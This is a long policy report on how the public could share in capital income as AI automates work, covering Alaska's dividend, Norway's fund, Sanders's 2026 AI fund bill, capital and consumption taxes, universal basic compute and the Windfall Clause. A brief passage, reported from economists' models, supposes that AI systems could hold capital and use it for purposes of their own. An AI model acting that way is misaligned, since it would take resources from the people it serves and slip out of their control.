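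The ban on sales did not protect shareholders from bad business decisions. The economist Steve Colt calculated that by 1993 the 12 regional corporations had lost about 80% of their original cash in ordinary business operations. Several survived because of natural resources and a tax rule that let them sell their losses to profitable companies. Bering Straits and Chugach went through bankruptcy. The thirteenth corporation received cash but no land, and the state dissolved it in 2013, leaving its shareholders with worthless shares.

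The original law also gave nothing to children born after 18 December 1971. They could get shares only through inheritance, a gift, or a vote by existing shareholders to issue new ones. Several corporations have since issued such shares, some of which expire when the holder dies, as Roemer's would. Each new share reduces the payment on the old ones, so parents and grandparents who vote to include their descendants reduce their own dividends.

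### The right to sell

Ownership became concentrated in Russia, where people could sell their shares, and stayed widespread in Alaska, where they could not. This fits what Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect. But the two places also differed in many other ways, including inflation and the quality of their courts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the right to sell.

A share that people can sell is easy to lose. A swindler can take it, or the holder may need money for an operation and sell at whatever price a buyer offers. Someone whose labour is no longer needed would have no wages to replace it with. The right to sell is still valuable, because it lets people pay for an emergency and sell their stake in a badly run company before it fails.

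If people cannot sell their shares, they depend on whoever administers the scheme. The legislature can change the terms, as Congress did in Alaska, and directors can waste assets that shareholders have no way to withdraw. A ban on sales also needs policing, because people can evade it by borrowing against their dividends or signing a private contract to pass them on. Roemer wanted courts to refuse to enforce such contracts, but he expected foreign intermediaries to offer them anyway.

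Roemer's coupons are a compromise because people can leave a bad fund but cannot turn their stake into cash. A scheme could also limit people to spending the dividends and have them hold their shares through several competing administrators, which would reduce the danger from any one administrator but not from the legislature.

Banning people from selling their shares does not stop the rich from accumulating capital outside the scheme. If everyone holds equal, unsellable shares in 20% of capital, the rich can still reinvest their income from the other 80%. Their holdings then grow faster than the scheme's unless the scheme also reinvests or keeps receiving new shares.

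### Small shareholders and managers

Equal ownership gives people little control over companies. Someone who owns a hundred-millionth of a firm must do all the work of studying its accounts themselves, but receives only a hundred-millionth of any improvement that results. Each owner therefore has good reason to leave the work to others, which lets managers act much as they like. Children with Trump Accounts do not vote on company decisions, because the investment funds that hold the shares cast the votes.

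Roemer wanted banks to supervise firms, as he believed they did in Japan, because a bank that lends to a firm wants its money back. Trammell and Ho point out that a single state fund could vote shares on everyone's behalf more efficiently, though citizens would then have to control the state.

They also consider giving each citizen a switch that could shut down a piece of equipment, to imitate a worker's power to strike. They recognise immense risks in fitting these switches to critical infrastructure. The switches would also have to withstand an owner's attempts to remove them. One person's switch would stop very little, so many people would have to act together, as in a strike.

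## Sovereign wealth funds and citizen dividends

A government can own shares on everybody's behalf instead of giving them to each person. A *sovereign wealth fund* is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens. State ownership avoids the problems of hasty sales and scattered small shareholders, but citizens receive only what the government decides to pay them.

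### How a fund works

Many of the largest funds began when states saved income from oil or other minerals. A government can also build a fund by collecting taxes in company shares, accepting shares as gifts, or demanding them in exchange for something a company needs, such as an electricity connection. If it borrows to buy shares, the public gains only when the shares return more than the interest on the debt.

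The fund's managers usually vote its shares, under instructions from a ministry or from a board that politicians appoint. A separate rule sets how much the fund pays out each year. If the fund earns a return of r above inflation and pays out a fraction p of its value, it grows at about r − p. When the economy grows at a rate g, the fund keeps its share of the economy only if p is no larger than r − g. With a return of 10% and growth of 8%, it could pay out 2% a year. A fund that paid out its whole return would shrink relative to the economy, as would the holdings of a small shareholder who spent all their returns.

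A payout's safety depends on who can change the rule that sets it. A rule in a constitution is usually hard to amend, and one in an ordinary law is easier. A payout set in the yearly budget can be changed without an amendment.

### Norway's fund

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990. All of the state's net income from oil and gas goes into it, including taxes on oil companies and profits from the state's stakes in oilfields. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, puts its assets at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. The fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, and owns more than 2% of all European shares.

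Norway's central bank manages the fund and votes its shares, within limits set by the finance ministry. The fund rarely owns more than a few per cent of a company, so it often loses votes. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to about $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it. That month, parliament suspended the fund's rules for dropping companies on ethical grounds, because ministers feared the fund might have to sell its shares in the biggest American technology firms.

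Since 2001 Norway's government has followed a guideline that it should spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected real return. It first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. Three percent of the fund is about $11,700 a year per citizen, but no Norwegian has a personal right to any of it. The money goes into the state budget and pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of public spending.

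The guideline is not in the constitution, so a majority in parliament can depart from it, and in 2020, during the pandemic, the government spent more than 3%. The guideline has lasted because the main parties agree on it, in a country where most adults work and pay taxes.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and some related income into a Permanent Fund. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save part of the oil wealth for later generations and keep politicians from wasting it. The state may use the fund's principal only for investments that produce income. Spending the principal would require another amendment, which must be approved by two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters.

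The fund's income has much weaker protection. Under the amendment, it goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". In 1980 the legislature decided to pay some of it to residents, giving more to those who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck down that plan in 1982 as unequal treatment, and the state paid each eligible resident $1,000 instead.

The Alaska Supreme Court explains in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the dividend law starts with 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years. Half of that goes into a dividend account, which the state divides equally among people who have lived in Alaska for a full year. Since 21% of five years' income is 105% of an average year's, residents receive slightly more than half of the fund's average annual net income.

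The legislature followed the formula for more than three decades. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government.

### The veto and the court case

Oil prices collapsed after 2014 and left Alaska, which has no state income tax or general sales tax, with a deficit of several billion dollars a year. In 2016 the legislature approved the usual transfer to the dividend account, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut it to $695.65 million. An override needed the votes of three-quarters of all legislators, who met in July but did not vote on one. Residents received $1,022 each, about half of what they had expected. According to the Associated Press (2017), Walker called the veto his hardest decision as governor but said it was necessary if dividends were to continue.

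Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution forbids the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, because its framers wanted legislators to weigh every use of public money each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund. Wielechowski argued that this exception also covered the fund's income. If so, the dividend law had already set the money aside, the legislature did not need to approve the payments every year, and the governor had nothing to veto.

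The court ruled against him in August 2017. It read the exception as covering only the mineral revenue that the amendment sets aside for the fund. The words "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature keep the income in a separate account, but did not take it out of the yearly budget. The judges found no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant to give up control over that income. They noted that the legislature had approved the dividend money every year since 1982, apparently to avoid a conflict with the constitution. Unless voters amend the constitution again, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs."

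Alaska's dividend law is still in force, but Wielechowski complained in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* that the governor and the legislature could now ignore its mandatory wording.

### Payments since the veto

The legislature has set the amount itself since 2017, when it chose $1,100, according to KTOO's *PFD amount announced* (2017). In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to pay the full dividend under the formula, about $3,000. The legislature approved $1,606 the next year. For 2025 Dunleavy proposed roughly $3,900 and the legislature approved $1,000, the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The latest payment is $1,200, of which $200 is energy relief according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), so the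 dividend itself is again $1,000.

| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | none |
| 2016 | $1,022 | none |
| 2017 | $1,100 | none |
| 2018 | $1,600 | none |
| 2019 | $1,606 | none |
| 2020 | $992 | none |
| 2021 | $1,114 | none |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

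Alaska's Permanent Fund has been a good source of public money but a poor source of personal income. Its dividend was $1,000 in 2025, the same as in 1982, when American prices were less than a third as high. Over that period, the fund grew from a few billion dollars to $83 billion. According to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), the 2025 dividend cost $685.3 million, or about 0.8% of the fund, while the fund paid for 50% to 60% of the state's operations.

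Cutting everyone's dividend by $1,000 has the same effect as a tax of $1,000 on every resident, including children. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, Keithley (2026) argues that using the dividend to pay for government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. An income tax would have taken more from the rich, but the legislature has not passed one.

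Many Alaskan voters wanted full dividends, good schools and no income tax, which the state could not afford together, and the legislators who cut the dividend had all won elections. Since 2020, legislators have also approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, which suggests that they worry about voters. Even so, Alaskans did not receive the full dividends set by law, despite a large majority in an advisory vote and the election of a governor who had promised to pay them. The fund survived because the constitution protects its principal. Dunleavy proposed protecting the dividend in the constitution too, but the legislature has not put that to the voters.

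### Senator Sanders's bill

On 18 June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that would give a federal fund half of every large AI company. It covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robots. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

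Each company would pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, so existing shareholders would keep their shares but own only half the company. The fund would also receive one new share for every share the company later issued to anyone else. Its stake would be better protected against dilution than most holdings, because new investors could not reduce its half and successful new companies would also have to give it half of their shares once they passed the threshold.

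Seven commissioners would vote the shares and choose as many company directors as those shares allowed. They would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this cost the company money.

The payout is less certain than the stake. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that 5% of the fund's value could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend up to 5%, and lets Congress divide the money between direct payments and other purposes, such as health care and housing. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is about $1,020 per person only if all of it goes to direct payments. As in Alaska, the amount would depend on a yearly decision by the legislature.

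The fund might also lack the cash for its payments. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the dividends companies pay their shareholders, and acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Cameron points out in the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) that technology companies usually pay dividends of about 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% Sanders is counting on. At that rate, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. Cameron also doubts that the companies would keep their value after the government had taken a 50% stake in them with the stated aim of slowing them down.

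Citizen dividends would be larger if AI companies came to dominate the economy. If the covered companies earned half of all national income and paid it out, the fund's half of that payout would give each person a quarter of average income.

Shareholders would probably challenge the tax as a seizure of their property. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* replies that governments need not collect taxes in cash, citing a 1929 case in which the US Supreme Court let Maryland collect one in oyster shells. However, a tax paid in empty shells takes much less from owners than a tax that takes half of a company.

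The bill is unlikely to pass soon. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action since the day Sanders introduced the bill, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Sanders could introduce it again.

### Voluntary stakes and a British fund

Others want companies to give the public much less. Brad Gerstner, an investor who campaigned for what became Trump Accounts, favours smaller, voluntary stakes. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes a voluntary plan, associated with OpenAI and President Trump, in which AI companies would donate shares to the federal government. It cites industry estimates that the stakes would be 1% to 5%. By Sanders's valuation, 5% of the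 same companies would be worth about $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American around $100, if the companies' dividends were large enough to cover it.

None of these offers is binding yet. Cameron cites a July report that OpenAI had suggested that it and other large AI companies each give 5%. Cameron also cites a later report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately denied any such plan.

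Trump has supported the idea but has not published a plan. In 2025 he ordered two departments to draw up proposals for a national wealth fund, and his administration has since taken stakes in companies such as Intel. In June 2026 he said he would meet AI companies to discuss making the American public "a partner". When asked in October about taking a national share, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

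In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) suggests a National AI Dividend Fund, which would give the state a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help a company make a profit. He points to data centres that cannot get an electricity connection until 2033, and sees value in solving that problem. This approach would give the state bargaining power that a government waiting for donations lacks, but it would limit the fund to companies that need something from Britain. Byrne made the suggestion in a blog post in August, not in a bill.

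### The opinion poll

In July 2026 news outlets reported that nearly 70% of Americans wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), conducted on 18 and 19 June, the day Sanders introduced his bill and the day after. The polling firm told 849 people that a senator had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and asked whether they supported or opposed this. About 21% supported it strongly and 48% somewhat.

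Another 841 people got the same question with Sanders's name in it, and support fell to 64%. Among Republicans it fell from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

These numbers show that the idea appeals to people well beyond the left, but they probably overstate how firmly those people support it. The question did not offer "don't know" as an answer. It also left out who would vote the shares, what the fund would pay and what might happen to investment. The phrase "owned by the American public" is also more favourable than a description such as "controlled by commissioners whom the president appoints".

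### Regulating companies and owning them

A government that owned half of an AI company would also write its safety rules, investigate its mergers and buy its products. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that such companies could use the government's board seat to obtain rules that keep out competitors. The fund would also appoint directors with the same goals at rival companies, although American law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competitors. Sanders's bill bans the fund from coordinating rivals, but the think tank doubts that anybody could enforce the ban.

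Citizen dividends might also weaken safety regulation. If a dangerous model earned $100 billion a year, banning it would reduce the income that funds everyone's payments. Voters who live on those payments might oppose the ban. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies like the idea of a public fund partly because it could protect them from regulation.

Sanders expects public ownership to restrain companies, because commissioners with half of the votes could stop a company from releasing something harmful even where no law forbade it. Cameron replies that a government can regulate without buying shares, and that it cannot both slow a company down and depend on its growth for income. The government already has a similar conflict of interest because it taxes corporate profits, so it loses revenue when it restricts a profitable business. A 50% stake would make that conflict much larger.

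Norway keeps the roles of owner and regulator apart. Its wealth fund owns shares only in foreign companies, which other governments regulate. The state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but a separate agency supervises safety in the industry. An AI fund could also separate the roles by holding non-voting shares and leaving safety to a regulator that had no part in paying dividends. This would mean giving up the control over AI companies that Sanders wants.

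### Depending on one industry

Norway turns oil money into shares in thousands of companies, so that its pensions do not depend on oil. Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies. If their valuations collapsed, the public's fund would lose most of its value, even though his office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses.

However, this concentration is partly an advantage for non-producers. If AI takes over most work, AI companies should earn a great deal just when people need another income. If AI disappoints, the fund will pay little, but most people will still have wages. The bill would also cover chip makers, data centres and robot companies, so the fund would keep much of its income if profits moved from software to hardware, as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect. The fund would gain nothing if most of the profits went to owners of land or energy,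 or to companies abroad.

### People in other countries

The bill describes AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence", but pays only Americans. AI companies used books, songs and conversations from all over the world to train their models, and most people who might lose their work to those models live outside the United States.

Sanders's tax would also reduce what foreigners own. Norway's fund holds shares in most of the large American technology companies, and the tax would halve its stake in their AI businesses. A foreign government could set up its own fund to buy shares, but poor countries have little money for that, and Byrne's approach would work only where companies want to build. Americans could vote to share the American fund's income with other countries, but nobody outside the United States could make them.

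### Control of the state and the fund

A sovereign wealth fund lets whoever controls the government also control a large part of the economy. Sanders's bill tries to limit this. The president would have to choose commissioners from congressional leaders' lists, no more than four of the seven could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

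These limits are weaker than they look. The Senate majority leader or the Speaker of the House would supply all the lists, so one party could often control both the lists and the appointments. Members of other agencies have similar legal protection against dismissal, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two federal labour boards while they challenged their dismissals. Congress could also amend or repeal the whole scheme.

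Alaska's constitution protects its fund but not the payments. A constitutional amendment that protected both would be much harder to undo than an ordinary law. Giving citizens individual shares would make it harder to take everything in a single decision. Both protections still depend on a government that obeys the courts. A large fund might make that less likely, because a government funded by investment income has less need of its citizens' taxes, as is already the case in some oil-rich states.

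## Tax-funded basic income and rights to computing power

A government can also leave every share with its present owner, tax what the owners earn and distribute the money to everyone. *Universal basic income* (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, and no country has a permanent one. Trials have mostly found that recipients felt better, felt more secure and worked almost as much as before, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. The trials did not test whether payments would continue once the people who fund them no longer need the recipients.

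Suppose all income comes from capital, and the government taxes it at 20% and divides the revenue equally. Everyone then receives 20% of average income. People without assets live on that, and someone with an average holding gets back what they paid.

Now suppose the government freezes the payment while the economy grows by 20% a year. After ten years average income is about 6.2 times as high, so the payment is worth about 3% of it and a 3% tax would fund it. Owners could keep the other 17% of their income without anybody voting to abolish the basic income.

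### How the payment rises

A payment that rises only with prices is frozen in this sense. At 3% growth, it falls slowly relative to average income, and after ten years it would still be worth about 15% of that income. Britain linked its basic state pension to prices alone from 1980. Over the next three decades, the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth, even though pensioners vote in large numbers. The government then restored a link to earnings. At 20% growth, a similar fall relative to average income would take two or three years.

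Tying the payment to earnings would not help non-producers. In Restrepo's model, wages stop rising in the long run while output keeps growing, so the payment would stop rising too. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka suggest tying it to total output or to the total stock of capital. The simplest version is to pay out a fixed percentage of tax revenue. The payment then falls when revenue falls, which is hard on people with no other income, so the government would need a reserve or a guaranteed minimum.

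What support is indexed to also determines how the tax rate changes. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik 2026) models an economy in which workers who help build AI pay taxes to support workers whom AI displaces. Keeping displaced workers' consumption at its earlier level requires a tax rate that first rises and later falls, because growth makes the same support cheaper. Promising only that nobody will be worse off than today therefore implies an eventual tax cut for owners. To maintain displaced workers' share of GDP instead, the rate has to keep rising as the wage gap widens. Under full automation the rate could stay constant, since non-producers' wages would already be zero.

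### What a government could tax

The table gives the payment that a 20% tax on each base would fund, as a percentage of average income. The figures for today use rough American shares, and all of them assume that people do not change their behaviour to avoid the tax.

| Tax base | Payment today | Payment under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 12% | close to 0% |
| Income from capital | 8% | close to 20% |
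| Consumption | 13% | 10% if people consume half of output, 1% if they consume a twentieth |
| Land and other natural resources | 1% | about 1% until they become scarce |
| AI software | close to 0% | close to 0%, perhaps after a temporary rise |

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax consumption first. A yearly tax on income from capital penalises people who save, because they pay again each year that they wait to spend. A constant tax on consumption takes the same fraction whenever they spend, so it gives them no reason to spend sooner. A 25% sales tax takes $25 of every $125 a shopper spends, or 20%. Once nobody earns wages, this has the same effect as a one-time 20% tax on everybody's existing wealth, but the government collects it gradually and without seizing anything.

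In Korinek and Lockwood's model without labour, the government could keep raising the consumption tax until everyone consumed nearly the same amount, without slowing growth. Real governments would hit a limit much earlier, because people evade high sales taxes and do not pay them on what they make at home. A rich household with its own robots might make a great deal at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept some tax on capital as a second-best solution when the government cannot raise the consumption tax any further. Recipients of a basic income pay the consumption tax too, so with a 25% sales tax, a basic income of $100 buys goods worth $80.

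A consumption tax collects nothing from an owner who reinvests everything. In theory the owner or an heir will spend the money one day and pay the tax then, but non-producers need income in the meantime. Trammell and Patel add that if the rich doubt the tax will last, they may put off spending until a later government lowers it. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to fail altogether if a few owners already have nearly everything they want, or if AI systems hold the capital and use it for purposes of their own. Most output would then go into building more machines rather than into consumption that could be taxed.

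At that point, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital itself. They treat this as a harvesting problem, in which the government takes part of the AI-owned capital for people each year and leaves the rest to grow. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at about 4% a year. It rises to about 11% if people care more about a steady income and the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year.

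The difference between these rates matters a lot to someone with no other income. If capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the 11% rate at first pays more than two and a half times as much as the 4% rate. But after tax the capital grows by only about 7% a year, compared with 15% under the 4% rate, so payments under the higher rate fall behind after about 14 years. The higher rate would therefore be better for an elderly non-producer, and the lower one for a child.

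Existing corporate taxes could be a starting point, but they let companies deduct depreciation and interest, which leaves much of the ordinary return on capital untaxed. A harvesting tax would have to cover that return. The model also assumes that AI systems that own all the capital would pay the tax.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka prefer taxing capital to taxing consumption even while people own the machines. They ask which tax reduces inequality most, and a tax on capital falls more heavily on those who have the most. Korinek and Lockwood also consider the growth that a tax prevents. But both groups would tax capital if machines came to absorb most output.

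### Land, energy and AI software

Land is attractive to tax because owners cannot move it abroad and taxing it does not reduce its supply. Korinek and Lockwood would tax radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare earth deposits for the same reasons. They would also tax monopoly profits, because a company that earns more than it needs to stay in business would keep operating after paying the tax. In practice, tax offices struggle to distinguish these profits from rewards for taking risks, just as they struggle to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system.

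The larger problem is that the tax base is small. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at no more than about 5% of income. Nobody would want to own land if the tax on it exceeded what it could earn, so the tax could not go above 100% of those earnings. Even at that rate, it would pay each person no more than about 5% of average income. Urban land would raise the figure, at least while being near other people stays valuable, and so would a shortage of land and minerals.

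Governments already meter electricity, so they could tax the energy used by data centres and robots more easily than they could count robots. However, companies can increase the energy supply by building more solar panels, so an energy tax would partly be another tax on new equipment. It would also encourage companies to make their machines more efficient, which would help the environment but reduce the revenue.

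A *token tax* is a tax on the use of AI models, named after the small pieces of text that models read and write. At first it might reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital, because fewer people own AI companies than own other businesses. But if software becomes abundant and physical capital becomes the bottleneck, the software share of income shrinks towards zero. A 20% tax raises 2% of national income when software earns 10% of it, and 0.2% when software earns 1%. A company that owned both a model and the data centre running it could make the software share fall faster by charging less for the model and more for the data centre.

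Korinek and Lockwood see a place for token taxes as part of an ordinary sales tax, charged on AI services that people buy for themselves. They would exempt businesses, because taxing a firm's use of AI makes everything it produces more expensive. Taxes on robots and chips are different because these are physical capital, which would still earn income after software became cheap.

### Why capital becomes harder to tax

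A tax on capital has the largest base under full automation, but owners can move their investments abroad. Trammell and Patel think moving them will become easier.

The first is faster growth. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one country raises its tax. The investor leaves existing machines in place but puts all new investment into the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of it as the high-tax one after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this happens within a year. The shift is faster if machines wear out quickly, because the investor can replace them elsewhere.

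Factories also need workers today, and skilled workers live in particular places. Once robots can run factories, owners can build them almost anywhere. Eventually, companies might put factories and data centres in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Swiss banks needed access to a far larger economy. Other countries would have little leverage over a country that outgrew all of them combined, and Trammell and Patel warn that the country which attracts the most capital could do so in a world where capital alone drives growth.

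Trammell and Patel also see reasons why redistribution might become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep a large share of their income to reward hard work, and voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. AI might also help countries monitor a tax agreement, though they call this a tenuous hope.

Some governments could tax companies according to where their customers live. The tax scholar David Gamage proposes this in a collection of policy ideas published by Anthropic, along with a rule that treats a multinational and all its subsidiaries as one company. A robot factory in the ocean that sold to people in France would then owe tax in France. This works best while people are still the main customers, because if factories sold mostly to other factories, those customers could move too.

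Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that owners could escape even a worldwide tax by saving less. Suppose savers want at least 4% a year after tax. With a 20% tax, a machine must earn 5% before tax, so investors will not build machines that would earn 4.5%. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages, so in the long run they bear much of the cost of a tax meant to help them.

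This is a strong argument against a high tax on capital while most people still live on wages. It is weaker for non-producers, who have no wages to lose but would still be harmed by slower growth of the tax base. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this drawback and think it is worth accepting. A country could avoid the harm to workers by waiting until wages had disappeared before taxing capital, but it would then be passing the tax after most voters had lost the bargaining power their labour gave them and when capital was most mobile.

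### Universal basic compute

*Universal basic compute* would give every person a right to a share of computing capacity, which they could use, rent out or sell. Sam Altman suggested the idea as an alternative to cash on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. He wondered whether everybody might get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, a hypothetical future model, to use, resell or donate to cancer research. He did not explain what a person would legally hold, and the value of the right depends heavily on that.

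People who owned the chips themselves would have an asset that loses value fast. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, lose about 30% of their value each year, compared with 5% to 10% under the old rule of thumb for capital in general. Most of this loss comes from better chips arriving, not from wear. At that rate, chips worth $10,000 would be worth about $1,700 after five years and $280 after ten.

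The rent has to make up for the value that chips lose. In Albrecht's example, investors need 30% a year to cover this loss and another 3% to make waiting worthwhile. Chips worth $10,000 would then earn $3,300 in the first year after running costs, but their owner would have to spend $3,000 of that on new chips to keep the same amount of capital, leaving $300 to live on. An owner who spent all the rent each year would have almost no income from the chips after a decade.

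If people had a right to a fixed number of computations per year, the provider would be responsible for replacing chips. In Restrepo's model, enough computing capacity to reproduce a person's work would earn at least as much as that person's wage. A right to that much capacity could therefore replace a lost wage, but the income from it would be a shrinking share of a growing economy.

A right to a fixed percentage of all computing capacity would grow as total capacity grew. If machines had 99 times the capacity needed to reproduce everyone's work, dividing 20% of it equally would give each person the value of about 20 average wages. Restrepo's model rules out robots or electricity being scarcer than computing capacity. If they were scarcer, their owners would get much of that income, and a right that covered only chips would pay less. Credits for using a particular AI model would provide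 even less support, because they would lose value as software became cheap.

A person could not take their share of computing capacity home, because AI chips work in large groups and need power, cooling and fast connections, all of which the data centre's operator controls. The operator could raise its fees, refuse some uses or close an account, and a government could order it to do any of these things. If the operator were also the main buyer of computing capacity, it could largely set the price people received for their shares.

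Because the economy needs computing capacity, people with rights to it could gain leverage by refusing to rent it out, but they would depend on a court or a technical lock to enforce the refusal. Workers can strike by physically staying away, whereas the chips would stay in the data centre, where the operator could go on using them.

### Plan A's permits and dividend

A government could also charge companies for permission to build robots and chips. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, these charges fund payments to everyone. The nonprofit calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

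Countries agree to confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and to cap the total production of robots and computing equipment. Companies bid for tradable permits to build the robots and equipment. The American government pays most of its permit revenue to all American adults as a Citizen's Dividend.

Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports a dividend of $45,000 per person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. These are yearly payments, according to the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, which interviewed two members of the project. Paying about 270 million adults the 2032 dividend would cost around $12 trillion, more than a third of today's American GDP. The 2035 dividend would cost more than twice what the world now produces in a year.

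Such sums require extraordinary growth. In the scenario's economic model, world GDP rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the plan for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the cap limits growth to one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. The short-seller James Chanos joked that the payments would arrive at about the time SpaceX was worth more than global GDP.

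The permits could work without growth on that scale. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to build and will earn $100,000 over its life. Without a cap, companies would keep building robots as long as that was profitable, and competition might eventually push the earnings down towards the cost. A cap would keep robots scarce and their earnings above cost, so a company would pay the government up to $80,000 for a permit.

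Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka regard this as close to a tax on capital that funds a basic income, with the payment automatically linked to what capital earns. Like a capital tax, it leaves ownership concentrated. But companies must pay before they build, and a robot factory in a closely monitored zone is harder to hide than profits are.

The revenue depends on where the government sets the cap. If it sells a million permits at $80,000 each, it receives $80 billion. If it doubles the number of permits and the price falls to $30,000, it receives only $60 billion, so people who live on the dividend have a reason to defend the cap. If the price falls only to $60,000, revenue rises to $120 billion, and they have a reason to want the cap relaxed. Revenue also depends on how long a permit lasts. A company that bought a permanent permit would owe nothing more for that machine, so the dividend would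 depend on companies continuing to add machines.

Plan A deals with capital flight by having countries agree on the caps. If one country left the agreement and let companies build freely, bidders would go there and permits elsewhere would lose much of their value. The dividend therefore depends on the agreement holding, and an American legislature could also decide to keep more of the money.

In the scenario, the American government also sends money abroad, at first an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults. It excludes China because China has a similar boom. The foreign payment reaches $10,000 by 2035, when each American adult gets a hundred times as much. The foreign recipients cannot vote in American elections.

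## Profit-sharing pledges by AI companies

A company can promise money to people anywhere in the world without waiting for a government to tax it. A *windfall pledge* is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known version, a contract that a company would sign long before it had a clear prospect of such profits. OpenAI helped pay for the research.

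### What the Windfall Clause would pay

The Clause measures a company's yearly profits before tax as a share of world output, so economic growth and inflation cannot make ordinary profits count as a windfall. The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%.

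Suppose a company's annual profits equal 2% of world output. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it owes 1%, or 0.009% of world output, and on the last 1% it owes 20%, or 0.2% of world output. The total is 0.209% of world output, or about 10% of the company's profits. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, the company would earn $2.4 trillion and owe about $250 billion. Divided equally among everyone alive, that is about $30 per person per year.

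| Company's profits as a share of world output | Payment as a share of world output | Payment as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 50% | 21.8% | 44% |

If the money were split equally among everyone, the middle column would also show each person's payment as a percentage of average world income. One company would have to earn nearly half of world output before the Clause paid as much as a 20% tax on capital would under full automation.

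The small payments below 1% are meant to get companies used to paying and make it harder for them to argue later that they never intended to be bound. In 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough that it would have owed anything. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $160 billion before tax in 2025, so it would now owe roughly $400 million a year if it had signed.

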